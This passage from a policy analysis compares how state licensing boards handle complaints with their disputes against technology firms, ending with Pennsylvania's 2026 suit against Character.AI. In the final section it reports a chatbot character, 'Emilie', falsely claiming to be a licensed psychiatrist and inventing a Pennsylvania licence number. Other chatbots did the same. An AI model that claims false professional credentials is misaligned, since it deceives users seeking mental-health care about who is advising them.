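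Better evidence comes from doctors whom others had already identified as a problem. Hospitals and similar organisations had reported restricting or removing the privileges of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. According to Oshel and Steinbrook, state boards had ever taken action, even a reprimand, against only 51.8 percent of those doctors, and 54.1 percent of the 933 whom their peers had judged an immediate threat to health or safety. Some of the doctors who faced no action may have had a good defence, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

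Malpractice payments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had at least five payments on record, and boards had never acted against 75 percent of them. Surgeons in risky specialties are sued more often, and insurers sometimes settle weak claims to save money, so five payments do not prove incompetence, but they do give a board a reason to investigate.

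In 2023, 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in the data bank's service for alerting boards within 24 hours of receiving a new report about one of their doctors. Seven of those boards made no individual searches either. The service costs $2.50 per doctor per year, so a board with 30,000 doctors would pay $75,000. Subscribing does not guarantee action, since Massachusetts enrolled nearly all its doctors and still ranked 38th. But boards that do not buy this cheap service seem unlikely to set up a system for monitoring chatbots, for which no comparable database exists.

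### Caseloads and delays in California and Virginia

The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) shows that few complaints lead to charges. The board received 9,707 complaints about doctors in the year to June 2025. Its complaint unit dealt with 8,789, some of them from the previous year. The unit closed 7,584, sent 1,012 for investigation and passed 193 to staff who issue citations and fines. In the same year, investigators referred 445 cases to the attorney general for possible charges, or about one for every 22 complaints received.

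This low proportion does not prove the board is lenient. The Medical Board of California's *Board Enforcement Data* (2025) explains that the board must close a complaint if it lacks sufficient grounds to act. Staff found no violation in 1,489 of the closed complaints and insufficient evidence in another 1,601. They closed 1,586 because the board had no jurisdiction and 1,439 because the person who complained did not respond.

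A complaint about a therapy chatbot could easily end in one of the last two groups. Staff used to complaints about doctors might decide that a software company is outside the board's jurisdiction, although the board believes the state's practice act already forbids AI systems from posing as doctors. If staff did accept the complaint, they would probably need the user to hand over a very private conversation, and some users would stop answering. The board has a new unit that tries to get more information from patients. Between January and June 2025, the unit offered 765 interviews to people who had complained about the quality of their care, or to their representatives, and conducted 459.

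The board's summary of complaints and investigations does not separate unlicensed practice from complaints about doctors' work. The 27 cases the board referred for criminal action may include some impostors, but the table does not give the reasons for the referrals. Florida's health department does count unlicensed activity separately.

The Medical Board of California opens complaints quickly but then takes months to review them. Its *Enforcement Program Summary* (2025) gives an average of 155 days for the complaint unit to process a complaint in April to June 2025. The board reported an average of 180 days for July to September, and its *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) gives an average of 162 days at the end of June 2026. These figures cover only the first stage, after which a serious case still has to go through an investigation, and perhaps formal charges and a hearing.

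Virginia publishes figures on how long its health licensing boards take from opening a case to closing it. According to the Virginia Department of Health Professions' *Cases Closed in Less than One Calendar Year*, 70.9 percent of the cases its boards closed in the latest quarter had taken less than a year. The figure was 92.6 percent for pharmacy, 53.8 percent for social work and 22.5 percent for psychology. Psychology's figure has varied between 15.8 and 76.3 percent over 13 quarters, probably because the board closes few cases. Even so, the boards for the professions closest to therapy chatbots were among the slower ones.

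Virginia's boards are also falling behind. They had 4,174 open cases at the end of September 2022 and 5,667 at the end of 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Health Professions' *Cases Received, Open and Closed*. Over the same period, new cases per quarter rose by 38 percent and closures by 20 percent. A complaint about an AI product would join that backlog unless someone gave it priority.

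### What auditors found in Illinois

IDFPR matters more than most agencies here because it enforces Illinois's AI therapy act. The Legislative Audit Commission's *Review of Department of Financial and Professional Regulation Compliance Examination* covers the two years to June 2024, before the act existed. Auditors made 16 findings, 11 of which repeated earlier ones. None concerned how long IDFPR takes to investigate a complaint. The auditors mainly checked whether IDFPR followed the state's rules on money, staff and records, so their findings are only indirect evidence about enforcement.

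The most relevant findings concern board vacancies. Three of the 11 seats on the clinical psychologists' board were empty, as were three of nine on the social work board and three of seven on the marriage and family therapy board. Auditors have found similar vacancies since 2004. The department blamed the difficulty of finding volunteers and said it had since appointed many new members.

A case against an AI company may still go ahead when board seats are empty. According to IDFPR, the board only recommends discipline in medical cases, and the director of the professional regulation division decides. But vacancies leave the department with fewer clinicians to advise it on chatbots.

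Fines work only if the state collects them. In June 2024, $26.1 million of the $36.6 million owed to the department was at least 360 days overdue. The department responded that it had collected more than 98 percent of the money owed to it from 2010 to 2023. Both figures include fees and cover everything the department regulates, so neither shows how many fines went unpaid. An AI vendor has no licence to renew, so it has less reason to pay a fine than a professional does.

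Staffing has improved but is still thin. Mario Treto, who has led the department since 2021, told the Legislative Audit Commission (2026) that it had grown from under 400 employees to 489. That is about one employee for every 2,450 of its 1.2 million licence holders, and some of those employees supervise banks, estate agents and cannabis shops. Investigators have long been in short supply. Under an earlier head of the department, Deborah Hagan, nine people were handling 3,251 complaints against doctors, according to CBS News' *Illinois Agency Probing Doctor Complaints Has Only Nine Investigators*. Auditors had already criticised the department in 2006 for backlogs, staff shortages and improperly closed investigations, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois doctor disciplinary agency criticized* (2006).

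Yet Illinois ranks fifth in the country for serious action against doctors. Its board took 28 serious actions in 2020 and 78, 83 and 69 in the next three years. An understaffed agency can evidently still discipline doctors at a high rate, perhaps by concentrating on the worst cases, which Hagan described as the department's approach. But the department has done this work for decades, and its staff know how to recognize a dangerous prescription.

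It is hard to tell how quickly the department handles health complaints. In IDFPR's *Annual Report FY25*, the real estate division reports 983 complaints, 454 investigations and 195 cases referred to prosecutors. The chapter on professional regulation, which covers doctors and therapists, lists 64 complaints about cemeteries but gives no total for health complaints. IDFPR's *The Hub*, a web page about the department's progress, reports that it issued 126,947 licences in 2025 and shows how much call-centre waiting times improved, but not how long complaints take to resolve.

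This emphasis reflects the pressure on the department. At the 2026 hearing, Senator Rose complained that physician assistants were moving to Iowa because Illinois still took six months to license them. Applicants lose wages while they wait, and they call their legislators. Someone harmed by a chatbot is less likely to call theirs. In *Forward Together*, IDFPR's plan for the two years to June 2027, the department does promise to find and fix its complaint backlogs.

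IDFPR's financial division has also acted against unlicensed companies. In the year to June 2025, it fined several collection agencies tens of thousands of dollars and made them get licences. A payroll company agreed to a similar settlement. These cases show that the department can make a company comply, but Tarnwell's maker can't settle by getting a licence, because Illinois has no therapy licence for software. It would have to change or withdraw its product, so it has much more reason to fight than a collection agency that only has to apply for a licence.

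### A complaint compared with a chatbot's release cycle

Suppose a user had complained to California's medical board about ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. If the board's complaint unit had taken 180 days, its average for that quarter, it would have finished with the complaint on 3 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so the board would have had two new versions to consider before an investigator opened the file.

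The average gap between those three releases was 63 days. At that pace, five more versions would come out during a year-long case. In Virginia, most of the psychology cases closed in the latest quarter had taken more than a year. Companies also change how a chatbot behaves between named releases, often without announcing it.

A board could still pursue a fine for what the old version did, if it had saved the conversation. An injunction would be harder to justify, because the company would argue that it had fixed the problem, and the board would have to test the current version to show otherwise. A company that kept updating its product could make the same argument each time the board finished testing a version, even if it never intended to delay the case.

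The comparison is somewhat unfair to the boards. A new version may have the same fault as the old one. The averages also include complaints that need medical records and an expert's opinion, whereas an investigator can check an invented licence number in minutes. A board that gave priority to cases of invented licence numbers could finish the first stage well before the next release. It would have much more trouble keeping up if the case depended on whether the chatbot's advice was good.

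### Technical expertise

IDFPR's work on AI falls mainly to its Office of Innovation, which had one employee, Jake Hamilton, in the year to June 2025. Hamilton spent much of that year on cryptocurrency laws. The office also led an internal group on how AI would affect the agency, followed state and federal policy, and advised on legislation about AI in mental health. One person could not do this policy work and also test chatbots, preserve the results and explain them in court.

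The department's training was for more traditional cases. In June 2025, several investigators took a course for medical investigators that covered overprescribing, unprofessional conduct and how to testify at hearings. In *Forward Together*, IDFPR mentions AI only as a possible way to answer customers' questions. The omission is notable because the plan covers the first two years of the AI therapy act, though the department may have hired or trained people without putting it in the plan.

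IDFPR would also have to protect the sensitive records in any chat logs it obtained. The auditors found that it had no policy for classifying data and no disaster recovery plan. The department has since classified the data in its applications, but it was still working on other fixes when it last updated the auditors. Before handing over thousands of therapy transcripts, a company could reasonably ask how the department would protect them.

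California's medical board has hundreds of expert reviewers, but they must be practising doctors or midwives. A psychiatrist among them could explain why a chatbot's reply was dangerous. The board would probably also need someone who understands the software to show that the company could have prevented the reply, or that the fault affects other users. It could hire an expert for a single case, though the company would know far more about its own product.

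States could share this expertise instead of each hiring its own. *Advancing Medical Regulation*, a report from the leaders of the national federation of medical boards, describes a group developing guidance on ketamine therapy, weight-loss drugs and other poorly regulated treatments. Similar guidance on chatbots could help boards recognise a violation, but they would still need investigators to prove one. Pennsylvania has gone further than most states by setting up a task force on AI.

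### Money, due process and confidentiality

Boards and their departments usually blame slow or weak enforcement on a lack of money and staff. IDFPR gave the auditors similar explanations for many of their findings.

California's figures suggest that state budget rules can keep a medical board from hiring more investigators even when licence fees would cover the expense. In 2024–25, the state's medical board took in about $97.5 million, mostly from licence renewals, against a budget of $77.6 million. It also repaid the last of its loans from other state funds. But the state's 2024 budget law required agencies to eliminate vacant posts and reduce spending, so the board's budget and staff were due to shrink the next year.

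Illinois had a different problem. In the year to June 2024, IDFPR spent $117.2 million of the $176.3 million that the legislature had authorised, including $69.3 million of the $82.2 million for salaries and benefits. Authorisation does not guarantee that the cash is available, but the gap fits the department's account of struggling to fill vacancies. A larger budget would not help much unless the department could also hire faster. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5638* (2026) proposed $186.4 million for the whole department for the year from July 2026.

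Due process explains slow cases better than it explains differences between states. Every doctor, whether in Ohio or Indiana, is entitled to notice and a fair hearing before losing a licence. Wisconsin's board increased its serious actions from 14 in 2018 to 50 in 2023 despite these protections. Virginia's pharmacy board closes cases much faster than its psychology board, although both belong to the same department. The evidence available may account for some of that difference, since pharmacies keep records of what they dispense, while a case against a therapist may rest only on two people's memories of a conversation. Chatbot cases should be easier in this respect because the software produces a transcript.

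Confidentiality can make a board look less active than it is. In the year to June 2025, Illinois's real estate division imposed 282 public disciplines and 86 non-public ones. But secrecy does not explain the low rates in Public Citizen's ranking, which uses reports that boards must send to the federal data bank whether or not the public can see them. Secret investigations also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a board dropped a strong case against a popular chatbot.

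Boards can keep up with a growing workload. North Carolina's medical board opened a record 3,938 cases in 2025 and closed 3,842, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. But a board can close a case without acting on it, and North Carolina's ranked only 29th for serious discipline in 2021–23.

A licensing department can also learn to regulate an unfamiliar industry, as IDFPR did with cannabis in Illinois. It spent about $9.4 million on cannabis regulation in the year to June 2024, and its staff inspected licensed shops more than 600 times the next year. Cannabis shops need a licence from the department, so it knows where they are and can charge them for their own supervision. The department wants the professions and institutions it oversees to pay the full cost of each programme. Under the AI therapy act, Tarnwell's maker would pay no licence fee, so it would contribute nothing until the department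 won a case and collected the fine.

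## Boards against technology firms before generative AI

Cannabis shops in Illinois needed a licence from IDFPR, but technology companies usually start selling without one, and any objections come later. Licensing authorities have been objecting since at least 1997, when a Texas committee sued over a program for writing wills. Most of the disputes since then have ended, so the authorities' demands can be compared with what happened to the products and their customers.

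### Legal documents in Texas, North Carolina and Missouri

Parsons Technology sold *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program of legal forms, agreements and wills with instructions for completing them. The committee that policed legal practice in Texas had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. In January 1999 a federal judge agreed with the committee that selling the program was practising law, because Texas defined the practice of law to include preparing a will. The judge then permanently banned two versions of the program from the state.

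The ban lasted only a few months. The Texas legislature changed the definition of the practice of law to exclude software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit then cancelled the ban on 29 June, in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999). The committee had persuaded a judge that the old law supported it, but this made no difference once legislators decided to allow the sale of such programs. The exemption covers "computer software, or similar products", so a company offering a legal chatbot in Texas would certainly rely on it.

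LegalZoom fills in legal documents using customers' answers to questions on its website. As the ABA Journal reported, the North Carolina State Bar cleared the company to operate in 2003 but began fighting it in 2008. LegalZoom sued in 2011 to establish its right to sell documents, and the bar responded that selling them was practising law. In 2015, a few months after the Supreme Court ruled against the state's dental board, LegalZoom also filed a federal antitrust suit against the bar and individual bar officials.

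The two sides settled that October. *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* (North Carolina Superior Court, 2015) required a lawyer licensed in the state to review every template, including each part that might appear in a finished document. LegalZoom had to let customers see the blank template or their own document before they paid, and tell them that its forms did not replace a lawyer. It could not limit its liability or make customers sue in another state. These terms lasted up to two years while both sides lobbied for a law to replace them, and in 2016 the legislature passed one with similar conditions.

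LegalZoom (2015) announced that the settlement required no material changes to its business. Rawlings (2016) told the state's lawyers, in *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action*, that the bar had obtained the consumer protections it wanted. Both accounts could be accurate. The judgment required LegalZoom to "continue to ensure" that it met the conditions, which suggests that it already met most of them, but the judgment also made them enforceable in court. The two sides agreed to do without findings of fact, so neither had to prove anything about the quality of the documents.

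The settlement was sensible, but a board could not apply it unchanged to a chatbot. A lawyer can read every template on a website because the number of templates is limited. Tarnwell or a legal chatbot writes new text for each user, so a reviewer could check only a sample of its answers or test it before release.

In Missouri, customers sued LegalZoom to get their money back. A federal judge ruled in 2011, in *Janson v. LegalZoom.com*, that the company's document service went beyond selling blank forms and could count as unlicensed legal practice. LegalZoom settled with the customers and continued to operate in the state. The private suit achieved roughly the same result as the North Carolina bar's seven-year effort, and the customers also received money.

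### TIKD and traffic tickets in Florida

TIKD was a website and app for drivers with traffic tickets in four Florida counties. A driver uploaded a photo of the ticket and paid a percentage of its face value. If TIKD accepted the ticket, it paid a licensed lawyer a flat fee to defend the driver and covered any fine or court costs. It refunded the driver in full if they got points on their licence.

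TIKD's business was close to insurance. Suppose a driver pays TIKD $160 to deal with a $200 ticket, and TIKD pays the lawyer $60. If the court dismisses the ticket, TIKD keeps $100, and if the court imposes the full $200, TIKD loses $100. In this example, TIKD makes money before other costs if courts dismiss more than half of the tickets it accepts. TIKD chose tickets with an algorithm, and Florida courts dismissed an unusually large share of them.

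The Florida Bar asked the state supreme court in January 2018 to stop TIKD's service. A referee recommended dismissing the case because licensed lawyers did all the legal work and TIKD provided only administrative and financial services. The court disagreed by four votes to three in *The Florida Bar v. TIKD Services LLC* (2021) and permanently banned TIKD from the state.

The bar had produced no evidence that TIKD had harmed a customer, or even that a customer had complained. Justice Alan Lawson's majority opinion held that potential harm was enough, because TIKD might miss a court deadline or fail to pay a fine, and the court would have no power to discipline it. Lawson accepted that most customers got a "good deal" and that TIKD apparently did not routinely miss deadlines, but considered neither point relevant. TIKD's statements that it was not a law firm did not help it either, although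 the same disclaimer had protected legal software in Texas.

Justice John Couriel argued in dissent that the decision protected the traditional way of finding a lawyer and the businesses that depended on it. The list of outside participants in the Supreme Court of Florida's *The Florida Bar v. TIKD Services, LLC* gives this some support. The Ticket Clinic, a law firm that defends drivers, is named among the private lawyers who filed a brief supporting the bar.

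The majority's best argument was that TIKD's customers would have had no protection for their prepayments if the company went bankrupt. TIKD took payment in advance and promised to cover a fine that might come months later, whereas a law firm would have had to keep that money in a trust account. But the court could have dealt with that risk by requiring TIKD to use one too. Lawson wrote that new kinds of legal service should go through the court's rulemaking process, but that was little help to TIKD, which had just lost its only business in the state.

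TIKD also paused its services outside Florida, according to the Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Can an App Really Be Engaged in Practicing Law* (2021). A single state can therefore halt a small company's product nationwide. The case also gives the Florida Bar a strong precedent against a legal chatbot, because the Bar would not have to show that the chatbot gave bad advice. A chatbot would be an easier target than TIKD in one respect, since no licensed lawyer does the work.

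### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

In a 2011 letter, the Texas Medical Board told Teladoc, which connects patients with doctors by telephone and video, that its doctors were breaking a prescribing rule. The board interpreted the rule to require a face-to-face examination before a doctor prescribed any "dangerous" drug, and it threatened to discipline doctors who worked for the service, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Teladoc sued, arguing that the letter went further than the existing rule, and won.

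The board then rewrote the rule to make the requirement explicit. Teladoc responded in April 2015 with a federal antitrust suit, arguing that doctors on the board were using the rule to keep out a competitor. A judge blocked the rule the following month, before it took effect. In December the judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the board could not claim immunity because Texas did not actively supervise it, as JD Supra explains. The board appealed. The Justice Department and the FTC filed briefs, according to Healthcare Dive, and the board dropped its appeal in 2016.

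The Texas legislature settled the dispute in May 2017 with a law that lets a doctor and patient establish their relationship remotely. The Federal Trade Commission (2017) closed its investigation of the board in June because the law had overridden the board's rules. Teladoc ended its suit in November, after the board had adopted regulations consistent with the law, according to Healthcare IT News' *Teladoc drops Texas lawsuit as state adopts new telemedicine regulation*. No court decided whether the board had broken antitrust law or whether the telephone consultations were safe.

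Under the new law, the board can still discipline a doctor who treats a patient badly by telephone, but it cannot set a higher standard of care for telemedicine than for an office visit. It has to show that the treatment was bad, rather than assume so because the doctor and patient were in different places. This seems a reasonable division of work between a legislature and a board, although it took six years to reach.

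A board can put pressure on a company it does not license by threatening the professionals the company relies on, as the Texas board did with Teladoc's doctors. The doctors' careers depended on the board, and Teladoc had no service to sell without them. The board could not have pressured Tarnwell's maker this way, because the chatbot works without any professionals.

### SmileDirectClub in three states

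SmileDirectClub sold clear plastic teeth aligners by post. A technician scanned customers' teeth in one of its shops, or customers made an impression at home, and a dentist elsewhere reviewed the images and prescribed the aligners. The aligners cost $1,895, which the company said was 60 percent less than braces. Its lawyer said it had treated 750,000 people by early 2020. Dental boards in Georgia, Alabama and California tried to restrict it.

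In January 2018, Georgia's dental board, nine of whose 11 members were practising dentists, voted to require a dentist to be in the building during a scan. This would have removed much of SmileDirectClub's cost advantage. Governor Nathan Deal approved the rule under the law Georgia had passed to provide active supervision of its boards. In his certificate, he stated little more than that the board had authority to make the rule. In *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that a governor's approval does not guarantee immunity unless the governor has actually exercised judgement about the rule. The full court later vacated that opinion and, in *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2021), dismissed the appeal because the board members had brought it too early.

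The case, *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle*, returned to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, where Judge Steven Grimberg dismissed the suit in 2022 but allowed the company to try again. He ruled that scanning teeth for aligners "inarguably constitutes the practice of dentistry" under Georgia's practice act. Cancelling the board's rule would therefore not help the company, because the act already prohibited unlicensed people from doing the scans. If Illinois or California adopted a rule about therapy chatbots, an AI company that challenged only the rule could fail in the same way.

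Alabama's dental board, made up of six dentists and a hygienist, interpreted its rules to require a dentist on site. In September 2018 it ordered SmileDirectClub by letter to stop scanning customers' teeth without one. The company halted a planned expansion in the state. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, a state agency had reviewed the rule and concluded, without explanation, that it did not affect competition "at all". The agency could not have vetoed the rule, and no official outside the board reviewed the letter.

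The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with excluding competitors, and the board settled without admitting it had broken the law. The settlement bars the board for ten years from requiring an on-site dentist for these scans or obstructing remote aligner treatment. A public commenter worried that the settlement would leave the board unable to protect patients. The FTC replied that the board could still act against any Alabama dentist whose treatment fell below the standard of care.

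California's board had a stronger case because it began with customer complaints. Schneyer (2020), in *SmileDirectClub’s top dentist risks losing license in California crackdown*, reported that these led to a two-year investigation. The board then sought to revoke or suspend the licence of Jeffrey Sulitzer, SmileDirectClub's chief clinical officer, who on paper owned its dental practice in California. It accused him of gross negligence, fraudulently obtaining permits for shops the company really controlled, and helping an unlicensed company to practise dentistry. The company called the accusations false.

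SmileDirectClub and Sulitzer had already sued people connected with the board, accusing them of illegal raids on the company's shops and a campaign of harassment. The 16 named defendants included an investigator and the board's executive director. Each side described the other's case as retaliation. A trial judge dismissed the antitrust claim because such an investigation is part of a regulator's job.

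In *Jeffrey Sulitzer v. Joseph Tippins* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived part of that claim. Judge Margaret McKeown held that board members can conspire against a competitor even when using their ordinary powers. The court let the claim continue against dentists on the board, some of whom allegedly had practices within a few blocks of the company's shops. It upheld the dismissal of five defendants because the company had alleged nothing against them except that they were on the board. The court ruled only on whether the accusations were plausible.

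The litigation was a burden for the board. Its outside lawyers asked for a delay because they had other trials, and the judge moved the trial to August 2023 (Davis, 2022, *SmileDirect Opposes Dental Board’s Attempt to Delay Trial*). The company agreed to drop the suit in June 2023 (Law360, 2023, *SmileDirect Drops Antitrust Suit Against Calif. Dental Board*) and dropped the Georgia suit in December (Becker's Dental, *SmileDirectClub drops antitrust case against Georgia Board of Dentistry*). By then the company was going out of business.

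### What happened to SmileDirectClub's customers

The boards' supporters could point to reports of injuries. Schneyer found nearly 60 complaints to the FDA, some of them alleging loose or lost teeth, jaw pain or a misaligned bite. One man said his aligners had pulled out a molar in the second week. The Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that collects complaints about companies, listed 1,865 about SmileDirectClub.

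With 750,000 patients, that is one FDA complaint for every 12,500 and one complaint to the bureau for every 400. The company used this kind of comparison to defend itself, but it also asked some unhappy customers to sign confidentiality agreements before refunding them. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *AG Schwalb Announces SmileDirectClub Must Release Consumers Nationwide From Restrictive Nondisclosure Agreements* describes a settlement that required the company to stop using agreements that, in most cases, kept customers from posting reviews or complaining to regulators. Attorney General Brian Schwalb accused the company of burying complaints about injuries.

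Agreements like these keep complaints from reaching licensing boards, so boards can't infer a low injury rate from a low complaint rate. An AI vendor could do the same by offering refunds or free subscriptions to customers who agree not to complain.

SmileDirectClub filed for bankruptcy in September 2023 and closed on 8 December. It cancelled outstanding orders and its "Lifetime Smile Guarantee" but told customers on payment plans to keep paying, according to Associated Press' *Bankrupt SmileDirectClub shuts down, says its ‘Lifetime Smile Guarantee’ is canceled* (2023). The New York attorney general's office said tens of thousands of people were in the middle of treatment, in a release quoted by the orthodontists' association, the AAO.

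A year later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, recovered $4.8 million for more than 28,000 customers (Fortune, 2024), an average of about $170 each. Most customers had used the payment plan, which generally cost more than $2,500.

The collapse partly vindicated dentists who had opposed the company, because a business that treats people for months needs to be there when the treatment goes wrong. But the rules in Georgia and Alabama concerned who had to be in the building during a scan, and a dentist's presence would not have kept the company solvent. California's accusation came closer to the problem because it challenged the liability waivers that customers had to sign. A board mainly worried about unfinished treatment could have pressed for a reserve fund or an agreement for other dentists to take over the patients.

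It was attorneys general who got something back for customers. They used consumer protection law, which did not require them to prove that anyone had practised dentistry without a licence.

### Eye tests, maps and house prices

Three other disputes involved software that did something close to a licensed professional's work.

| Product | Objection | How the dispute went | What happened to the product |
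|---|---|---|---|
| Opternative, later Visibly: an online eye test that led to a prescription for glasses or contact lenses | South Carolina banned prescriptions based only on such a test in 2016 | Legislators overrode the governor's veto, and the company sued | The company left the state; the FDA later intervened nationally |
| Vizaline: software that turned written property boundaries into lines on satellite photographs | Mississippi's board for engineers and surveyors sued it in 2017 for unlicensed surveying | An appeals court revived the company's free-speech suit in 2020, and the parties settled | Vizaline stayed in business |
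| Zillow: automated estimates of house prices | Arizona's appraisal board told it that it needed an appraiser's licence | Zillow refused to withdraw the estimates | Zillow continued to publish them |

The eye test is the case that most favours the professionals. The American Optometric Association complained about Opternative to the FDA in 2016. The association had an obvious financial interest, since its members sell eye examinations, but its complaint had merit. In October 2017 the FDA warned the company that its test was a medical device being sold without the required clearance. The company, by then called Visibly, recalled the test in 2019.

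The FDA found that the company had skipped the process that would have required it to show that the test worked. It had not found that the test produced bad prescriptions. In 2022 the agency cleared a different Visibly product, which measures how sharply a person sees but does not determine a prescription. Patients are better off with a narrower test cleared after a review of the evidence than with an unreviewed test or a permanent ban. South Carolina's law had no equivalent route, because it banned the method no matter how accurate the test became.

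Vizaline took boundary descriptions from existing property records and drew them for small banks, which wanted to see roughly what land they were lending against. The company argued that it was communicating information, so Mississippi could not require a surveyor's licence for this work without satisfying the First Amendment. The trial judge held that licensing rules raised no First Amendment question. The Fifth Circuit rejected that view in *Vizaline v. Tracy* and told the judge to examine whether the state was regulating speech or professional conduct.

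The case settled before the judge ruled. The Fourth Circuit later upheld North Carolina's surveying rules against the drone photographer Michael Jones, so Vizaline did not establish a right to draw maps without a licence. But it made the board defend its rule, which may have been enough reason for the board to settle.

Zillow is the simplest of the three cases. The company was large, and its popular home value estimates carried a statement that they were not appraisals. The board sent letters, but the estimates are still available in Arizona.

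### Harm through licensed prescribers

The cases of Cerebral and Done suggest that boards are too reluctant to act against technology firms, whereas the disputes so far might suggest that they are too eager. Both companies offered online psychiatric care and grew quickly during the pandemic, when the federal government suspended the rule that patients must see a prescriber in person before getting certain controlled drugs. Both used licensed doctors and nurse practitioners, so nobody needed to interpret a practice act broadly to cover them.

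Federal prosecutors accused Done of making it easy to get Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit disorder, and of discouraging its prescribers from following up properly with patients. In November 2025, a jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody. In May 2022, the month it disclosed a federal subpoena, Cerebral announced that it would stop prescribing most controlled drugs. In 2024 it agreed to pay about $3.65 million to resolve an investigation into practices that encouraged improper prescribing.

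State boards could discipline all of the prescribers, but that power was poorly suited to the problem, which lay in how the companies paid people, how long they allowed for appointments and how they handled refills. A nursing board that investigated one nurse practitioner would see only that person's prescriptions for patients in one state. If the board took away the nurse practitioner's licence, the company could hire a replacement. Prosecutors could demand the company's internal messages and charge its executives.

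California tried to get around this limitation in its case against Sulitzer. By accusing the chief clinical officer of lending his licence to an unlicensed company, the dental board could challenge the company's structure in a disciplinary hearing. This method works only if a company has a licensed clinician and needs one. A telehealth company that adds an AI model to its service would still be vulnerable, because a clinician must sign the prescriptions. A company like Tarnwell's maker could avoid the risk by employing no clinicians, so a state that relies on this method creates an unfortunate incentive to do without them.

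### How often the boards succeeded

Excluding Missouri's private lawsuit and South Carolina's statute, state licensing authorities had nine disputes with technology companies. Only Florida's bar permanently stopped a product. North Carolina's bar obtained enforceable terms from LegalZoom, though the company was probably already following most of them.

The other authorities did worse. The Texas legislature overruled both the committee that banned legal software and the medical board. The FTC made Alabama's dental board withdraw its demands. Mississippi's board settled after an appeals court ruled against it. Arizona's board failed to stop Zillow. In Georgia and California, the company involved collapsed before a court ruled on the antitrust claims.

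One of these nine disputes ended in a lasting ban, but that is not a reliable success rate, because the disputes are on record only because a board acted and a company fought back. SmileDirectClub's experience gives some idea of how many cases are missing. In early 2020, the company announced that Florida had become the eighteenth state to reject complaints about it. If that is right, six boards rejected a complaint for every board described here that acted against the company. The count is the company's own, and some of those boards may have had reason to investigate but lacked the staff. Other states may never have received a complaint.

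Companies that gave in at once are also missing from the record, because a start-up that closes after getting a threatening letter, as Edge AI more or less did in Tennessee, leaves no judgment. The Institute for Justice, which represented both Vizaline and Opternative, is a campaigning law firm and will choose clients whose cases look strong. The recorded disputes therefore overstate how active boards usually were against technology firms and understate their success against small ones.

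The boards' success also depended little on how much harm they could show. Florida's bar won although no customer had been injured. California's dental board had patient complaints and a detailed accusation, but it spent more than three years defending its own members in court.

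## The first enforcement actions against AI chatbots

Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. *Character flaw*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott, describes the suit as the first enforcement action over a chatbot's alleged unlicensed practice of medicine. The board had no injured patient and relied on a 1985 practice act and one investigator's conversation with one chatbot.

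Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with those made by other users. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition, it has more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. The basic service is free, and a subscription with faster access costs $9.99 a month.

### The conversation with "Emilie"

William King, a Department of State investigator, used his government email address to open a free account while in Harrisburg. He created a character to interact with the others, then searched the site for "psychiatry" and got many results. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

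King wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration as a psychiatrist in Britain. When King asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

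The board's only claim in the petition is that the company practised medicine unlawfully by letting a character that presented itself as a licensed doctor talk to the public. The board argues that using the title of psychiatrist and giving a false licence number each amount to unauthorised practice. It does not allege that the advice was bad or that anyone followed it.

Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026, so the character was popular. But an interaction might be a single message, and the petition quotes only King's conversation. Nobody outside the company can tell how many users were looking for a psychiatrist rather than a story.

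The board asked the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop practicing medicine unlawfully. It did not ask for a fine. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, which announced the suit, said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply during the case.

An order worded like the petition would repeat the statute without telling the company what to change. The company could delete every character with a medical title, but users would make new ones. It could also filter the model's replies for claims about licences, which would catch such claims even from characters whose descriptions never mention medicine. Either change would remove the false credentials, but users could still talk with the characters about depression.

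### Who brought the Pennsylvania case

The medical board is the petitioner, but its parent agency, the Department of State, did the visible work. In February 2026 the department set up a 12-member AI task force, with a form, a hotline and an email address for complaints about chatbots. The task force also considers whether licence holders are misusing companion chatbots. King belongs to the department's enforcement bureau, and three of the department's lawyers signed the petition. The governor's office announced the case four days after the filing. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that this was the state's first lawsuit against a chatbot's owner over medical content.

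The petition does not show how much the doctors on the board contributed. If officials chose the target, the case is weak evidence about whether doctors use their boards to suppress competitors. Character.AI is also an odd target for a cartel, because a role-playing site probably takes few paying patients from psychiatrists. Elected officials have other incentives, since a case with a shocking transcript makes a good announcement even if the product is not the most dangerous one.

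The state sued within three months of the task force's creation, while California's medical board has averaged about 180 days just to process a complaint. Pennsylvania's investigator went looking for a violation and needed no medical records or expert opinion. A case about the quality of Emilie's psychiatric advice would have taken much longer.

It is less clear that the suit deterred other companies. A month later, chatbots on five other sites gave the news organisation Spotlight PA false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026). The department does not appear to have sued the operators of those sites.

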